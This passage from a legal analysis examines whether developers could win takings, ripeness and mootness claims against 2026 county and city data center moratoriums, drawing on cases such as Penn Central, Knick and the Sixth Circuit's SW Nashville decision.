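It is also unclear whether the county took the contracts at all. RCM Hill cited *RRI Realty Corp. v. Village of Southampton* (1989), a federal appeals court decision, to argue that an option to buy land can be property. The county could have answered with *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a profitable contract to buy steel, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. A moratorium that makes a land purchase unprofitable looks fairly similar, although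 Hill County restricted the use of the land RCM Hill had contracted to buy rather than acquiring it.

K&L Gates advises parties to data center deals to state in their contracts who owns and controls any claim for government compensation. Otherwise, in a deal like this one, the sellers would have a good argument that much of the money belonged to them.

### Whether the moratorium went too far

RCM Hill pleaded a per se taking and, in the alternative, a *Penn Central* taking. The per se claim would probably have failed, because the landowners could keep farming and the site was still worth about 7% of its contract price, a slightly larger share than the owner in *Palazzolo* had left. RCM Hill replied that a data center was the only economically viable use at the price it had agreed to pay. But on that reasoning, any buyer could turn a partial loss into a total one by agreeing to pay more for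 the land.

A 93% fall in property value counts for much more under *Penn Central*, but even a loss that large does not guarantee compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that reportedly reduced the value of one owner's land from about $800,000 to $60,000. That case predates the modern takings test, but *Penn Central* cited it as an example of a severe loss that did not require compensation.

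The 93% figure also applies only if the site could never have a data center. Hill County had planned a one-year pause, so a buyer in May 2026 would presumably have paid more than the farm price for land that might be open to data centers again in 2027. If the land was worth $80 million with a data center and an investor wanted a 10% annual return, waiting one year would reduce its present value by about $7.3 million, and waiting two years by about $13.9 million.

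The actual pause lasted only 23 days, going by the dates in Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026). At the same 10% rate, a delay of that length costs a little under $500,000. RCM Hill could have claimed more if the moratorium had kept it out of the ERCOT study, but the county repealed the moratorium more than a month before the company's first deadline.

RCM Hill had a better argument about its expectations. It had Brassell's letter about the county's lack of permits, and Texas law gave it little reason to expect a moratorium. Still, *Penn Central* protects expectations backed by investment, and the company had not yet paid most of the $80 million. The letter also described the existing rules without any promise that the county would keep them.

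One of the company's arguments about the character of the county's action was that the moratorium made data centers bear the whole burden of a study meant to cover all industrial development. The complaint is reasonable, but the moratorium also covered energy storage and power generation, and a county can hardly study the effects of new projects without pausing some of them.

RCM Hill also argued that the moratorium was more likely to be a taking because it was illegal. *Lingle v. Chevron U.S.A.* (2005) makes that argument difficult because the Supreme Court treated a regulation's validity as a separate question from whether the owner deserves compensation. Although a plaintiff may plead inconsistent theories, RCM Hill might not be able to win both its challenge to the moratorium's legality and its claim for compensation. If the county had no power to act, it could argue that it had not taken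 anything for public use. Courts have differed on whether an unauthorized act can be a taking.

RCM Hill's second takings count relied on the Texas constitution, which requires compensation for property that a government damages as well as property it takes. Texas courts apply tests that are close to the federal ones and hard to meet. In *Sheffield Development Co. v. City of Glenn Heights* (2004), which the company cited, the Texas Supreme Court rejected a takings claim over a rezoning that had halved the value of a developer's land.

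RCM Hill would probably have recovered nothing for a 23-day moratorium. It might have recovered something if the moratorium had lasted a year and made it lose a place in the ERCOT study. KXXV reported that the $100,000 the county paid in the settlement covered attorney fees, so the amount does not show what the takings claim was worth.

### When a claim is ripe

A federal court will not hear a takings claim until the government has reached a final decision about how its rules apply to the developer's property. Before then, the claim is unripe, meaning too early, because a judge cannot decide whether a restriction goes too far without knowing what the government will allow on the land.

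Owners once also had to seek compensation in state court before suing in federal court. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), so RCM Hill could go straight to federal court. An owner must still show that the government has committed itself to a position. The Court called this requirement "relatively modest" in *Pakdel v. City and County of San Francisco* (2021), and an owner can meet it without exhausting every local appeal.

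The Sixth Circuit applied these rules on August 14, 2026, in *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville*, a dispute over a planned apartment building. Judge Hermandorfer explained that the owner had bought a derelict building in 2022 on land zoned for apartments by right, and applied for site-plan approval that June. The city's planning commission then put an indefinite hold on the application because the city might need part of the land for a major road.

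SW Nashville said the hold made its land impossible to develop or sell and cost it about $200,000 a month. It sued in May 2024, after trying for more than a year to advance its application. The city moved the case to federal court and argued, among other things, that the company had sued too late. The trial judge dismissed the takings and due process claims as premature, reasoning that the city had made no final decision because it had neither granted nor denied the permit.

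The Sixth Circuit reversed. The company was challenging the city's decision to stop processing its application, not the pace of processing, and Hermandorfer called that "a property-use decision made, not a decision delayed." The city had barred all development and offered no way to have that decision reconsidered. By oral argument, its lawyers had conceded that the hold was final enough for a court to review.

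The panel's ruling let the suit proceed but did not decide whether the hold was a taking, whether the claims were too late, or whether the planning director had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The length of the delay could still matter, because courts usually require an extraordinary delay to find a taking.

The finding that the city's decision was final may even help the city argue that the suit came too late. If the city reached that decision in June 2022, SW Nashville waited almost two years to sue, and Tennessee generally allows only one year for Section 1983 claims. The company could reply that each month of the hold caused a new injury. A developer facing a similar hold would probably be safer suing within a year, even if officials are still discussing a solution.

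On November 2, the Nashville Post reported that the city had bought part of the site for $18.97 million. In *Metro pays $18.97M for East Bank property tied to lawsuit*, Williams identified the developer as Stillwater Capital of Dallas. It is unclear whether the purchase settled the lawsuit. The payment does not show that the city owed compensation for the hold, because a city that wants land for a road has to buy it anyway.

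### Ripeness in the data center suits

*SW Nashville* helps developers with by-right land when a city refuses to process their permits, as DC BLOX says happened to it. The ruling binds federal trial courts throughout the circuit, so Thor Equities could cite it against Urbana. However, a state-law challenge to the city's power may not require the same kind of final decision.

Unlike the hold, a data center moratorium normally has an end date, and it stops one kind of building while leaving the owner free to build others. These differences could help a local government, but they should matter more to whether the moratorium is a taking than to whether the claim is ripe, because neither creates doubt about how the moratorium applies to a particular data center.

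A waiver procedure is a better ripeness defense. Hermandorfer cited the Sixth Circuit's earlier rule that a zoning decision is not final until the owner has applied for a variance and been refused. Hill County's moratorium allowed waivers, and RCM Hill apparently did not request one. The company argued that the waiver standards were too vague, and that it did not have to apply for a waiver because the county had no power to require one. The first argument is reasonable, but a cautious developer would still have sent a short application and waited for the answer.

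In Chatham County, ECO TIP West asked twice for an exemption and received a written refusal. ExoticRidge had no similar option because the Hawkins County ban provided no variances.

### What survives a repeal or an expiry

A case can also end as moot if the court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief. If a county repeals its moratorium, a judge usually has no reason to forbid its enforcement, but can still order payment for harm the moratorium has already caused.

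Four of RCM Hill's seven counts mainly sought declarations and injunctions, including one count under a Texas rule against retroactive laws and laws that impair contracts. The June 4 repeal probably made most of that relief unnecessary. The other three, the two takings counts and the federal due process count, sought money for past harm and could have continued after the repeal.

The company had prepared for a repeal by citing *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that a government must pay for the period when a regulation took property, even if it later withdraws the regulation. This rule applies only if a taking occurred. The Supreme Court had assumed that one had, but when the case went back to California, the state's Court of Appeal held that there had been no taking.

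RCM Hill also asked for nominal damages, a token sum awarded for a violation of rights without proof of financial loss. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such a request can allow a case to continue after the government has dropped the disputed policy. A developer might therefore still get a ruling on whether a moratorium was constitutional, even if it ended quickly. Nominal damages are less useful for a takings claim, which depends on how much the owner lost.

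A repeal does not always end the request for an injunction either, because courts are wary of a defendant that stops its conduct just to escape a ruling and may start again. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle* (1982), the Supreme Court decided the case even though a Texas city had removed the disputed language from its ordinance, because the city had said it would restore the language if it won. RCM Hill could have pointed out that Brassell still wished the county could stop every project. The county could have answered that it was unlikely to repeat a vote that had exposed it to a $100 million claim.

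Nashville's moratorium expired on December 1 after 133 days. Community groups had asked for an extension, and the Metro Council was advancing a bill to make data center operators plan for closing their facilities, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Expires as Council Advances Decommissioning Bill* (2026). Once the moratorium expired, an injunction against it was no longer needed, though a new moratorium could revive the dispute about pauses.

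DC BLOX can still seek damages for the 133 days, but it may have trouble showing that the moratorium caused its losses. If the permanent regulations validly apply to the company, it could not have built there even without the moratorium. The moratorium did delay the project if the company had a vested right to the old rules, so its damages claim depends on the same vesting question as its due process claim.

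The regulations have no end date, so *Tahoe-Sierra*'s reasoning about temporary restrictions would not protect them from a takings claim. But according to Focal News, the site's zoning also allows offices and warehouses, so DC BLOX would struggle to show a total loss under *Lucas*, even if the land is worth much less than the $23 million it paid.

### How long the courts took

The table compares the length of each restriction with the progress of the case against it up to early December 2026.

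| Restriction | Length | Progress of the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Hill County | Planned for 12 months; lasted 23 days | Repeal after 8 days; no ruling |
| Imperial County | 45 days, then extended to a year | Ruling against the county after about 2 months |
| Chatham County | Up to 12 months | Exemption for ECO TIP West after about 5 months |
| Nashville, data centers | 133 days | Dismissal after about 8 weeks, with leave to refile at least some claims |
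| Eagan | Until February 17, 2027 | No ruling apparent after more than 5 months |
| Hawkins County | Permanent | No ruling apparent after 8 months |
| Nashville, SW Nashville's site | Indefinite, from June 2022 | 27 months to a ruling that the claims were ripe |

State judges in California and North Carolina ruled while the moratoriums still had months left. Both could rely mainly on documents, such as an ordinance and a set of permits. A takings claim usually takes longer because it also requires appraisals and evidence about what the owner expected. The Tahoe owners, for example, sued in 1984 and lost in the Supreme Court in 2002.

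A one-year moratorium will probably end before a developer's lawsuit for compensation does. The claim survives the end of the moratorium, but the developer has to pay its lawyers and keep or replace its land contracts in the meantime.

Courts can hear an otherwise moot case if the challenged action ends too soon to be fully litigated and is likely to recur between the same parties. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a case about government contracts, the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full judicial review, so a twelve-month moratorium should easily meet that part of the test. The developer must also show a reasonable chance of facing another moratorium. That would be easier in Imperial County, where staff have been drafting a replacement, than in Hill County.
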